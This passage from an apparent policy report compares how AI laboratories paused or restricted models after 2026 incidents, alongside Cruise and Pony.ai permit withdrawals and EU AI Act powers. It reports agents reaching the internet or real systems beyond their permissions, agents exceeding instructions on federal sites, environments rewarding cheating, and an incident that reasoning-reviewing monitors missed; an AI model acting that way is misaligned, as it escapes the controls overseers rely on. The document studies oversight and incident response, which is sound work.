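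Anthropic had previously restored training environments one by one. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as tasks that rewarded cheating, and returned each to use only after repairing it. But some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments remained in use longer than they should have.

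The later assessment also tested the monitors on the three original incidents. The new blocking monitors caught the incidents reliably, and the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Another set of monitors, which review the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. To avoid this kind of error, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

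All of these restrictions came long after the first failure. Anthropic's initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some that it should have included. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic for starting its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

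### OpenAI's broad pause in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside service, although it was not supposed to have access to the live internet. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was about five times as long as the August rule allowed.

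OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The broad definition avoids arguments about what counts as a tool and stops an agent from switching to one that a narrower definition would have missed, but it also halts harmless work. OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the internet. Once that assumption proved false, OpenAI could no longer rely on the safety case to justify running similar models, which is the situation Shajari's proposal is meant to detect.

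Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure, hours earlier, that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites during the summer. OpenAI's report instead attributes the pause to the incident of 20 September. The disclosure may have affected the timing, but OpenAI's explanation fits the scope of the pause better.

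OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's figure of 11 days, which apparently counts from the day of the incident. According to Condon, OpenAI decided to stop everything else on 25 September, so the broader pause may have lasted only about six days.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, including more routes to the internet, which OpenAI then fixed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training restarted without internet access. OpenAI will not resume training the model involved in the incident, even though the training process had already penalised what it did.

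The main weakness in these terms is that OpenAI set the conditions, did the testing and decided that the results were good enough. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI replied that it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

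OpenAI has since moved towards requiring evidence before work starts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, it argues that every frontier reinforcement learning run should need structured safety documentation before it continues. It treats a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as a long-term aim. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a statement from October, describes the offline environments the company now uses. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also covers internal use, public release and incident response.

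### Comparing the withdrawals

| Case | Trigger | Scope | Population | Duration | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, 2021 | One crash | A driving permit | The company's cars in California | Into 2022 | Safety driver required |
| Cruise, August 2023 | A series of disruptions | No change for the remaining cars | Half the fleet | About two months, until the suspension | Overtaken by the suspension |
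| Cruise, October 2023 | Unsafe cars and alleged misrepresentation | Driverless testing and commercial service | All Cruise cars in California | No set end; never lifted | Steps set by the DMV |
| OpenAI, long-running model, 2026 | Unforeseen misconduct | All internal use | One model | Not published | Replay test, then limited use with a monitor |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's capabilities | Running code and internet tools; some training | Frontier models in research | Two weeks for training; varied for other work | Review of each type of work |
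| Anthropic, evaluations, 2026 | Unauthorised access to real systems | Security evaluations | Unreleased models | Ended by 31 August | Isolation, clear limits and monitoring |
| Anthropic, training, 2026 | The same incidents | Higher-risk training environments | Unreleased models | Several weeks; longer for some | A blocking classifier, and review for some |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Unauthorised internet access | All tool use, broadly defined | The most capable models | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Repairs and attempted escapes; no internet access |

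The September pause is the best evidence here for a broad response. A narrow one would have ended that training run and closed the gap the agent had used, but left open the other ways out that OpenAI's later tests found. OpenAI could have looked for these while training continued, but the agents in training might have found them first. However, OpenAI reports that none of the routes was trivial to exploit without its monitors noticing, so the risk of continuing may have been modest.

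The same incident shows that a broad pause achieves little if the investigation misses something. OpenAI had stopped a great deal of work in July and August and strengthened its environments, yet an agent escaped in September. More time might not have helped. Tests in which agents tried to escape found problems that the earlier work had missed.

The laboratories began with broad restrictions, but most of their lasting ones were narrow. OpenAI resumed training but did not restore internet access, and Anthropic resumed evaluations with isolation as the default. In both companies' incidents, agents had been able to do something nobody meant to permit, as at PocketOS, and the companies' permanent fix was to remove that ability.

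The laboratories' broad pauses were also easier to tolerate because they covered few models. The laboratories stopped research models and left their released products running, so the pauses mainly disrupted their own work. Suspending Cruise's permits ended a public service that the company never restored. This comparison doesn't show that broad pauses cause little disruption when customers depend on the agent.

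The laboratories' record probably also overstates how often broad responses happen. A company that blocks one action or cancels one credential has little reason to announce it, so narrow withdrawals that worked may have gone unreported, as may some that failed.

### The European Union's powers over models

The European Union's AI Act gives an outside authority, the European Commission, graded powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind most current agents. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to take measures to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, which Cruise's voluntary fleet cut was not.

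These powers are designed for models on the European market, so they may be of little use against a model that a laboratory is still training or testing internally, as in all the laboratory cases above.
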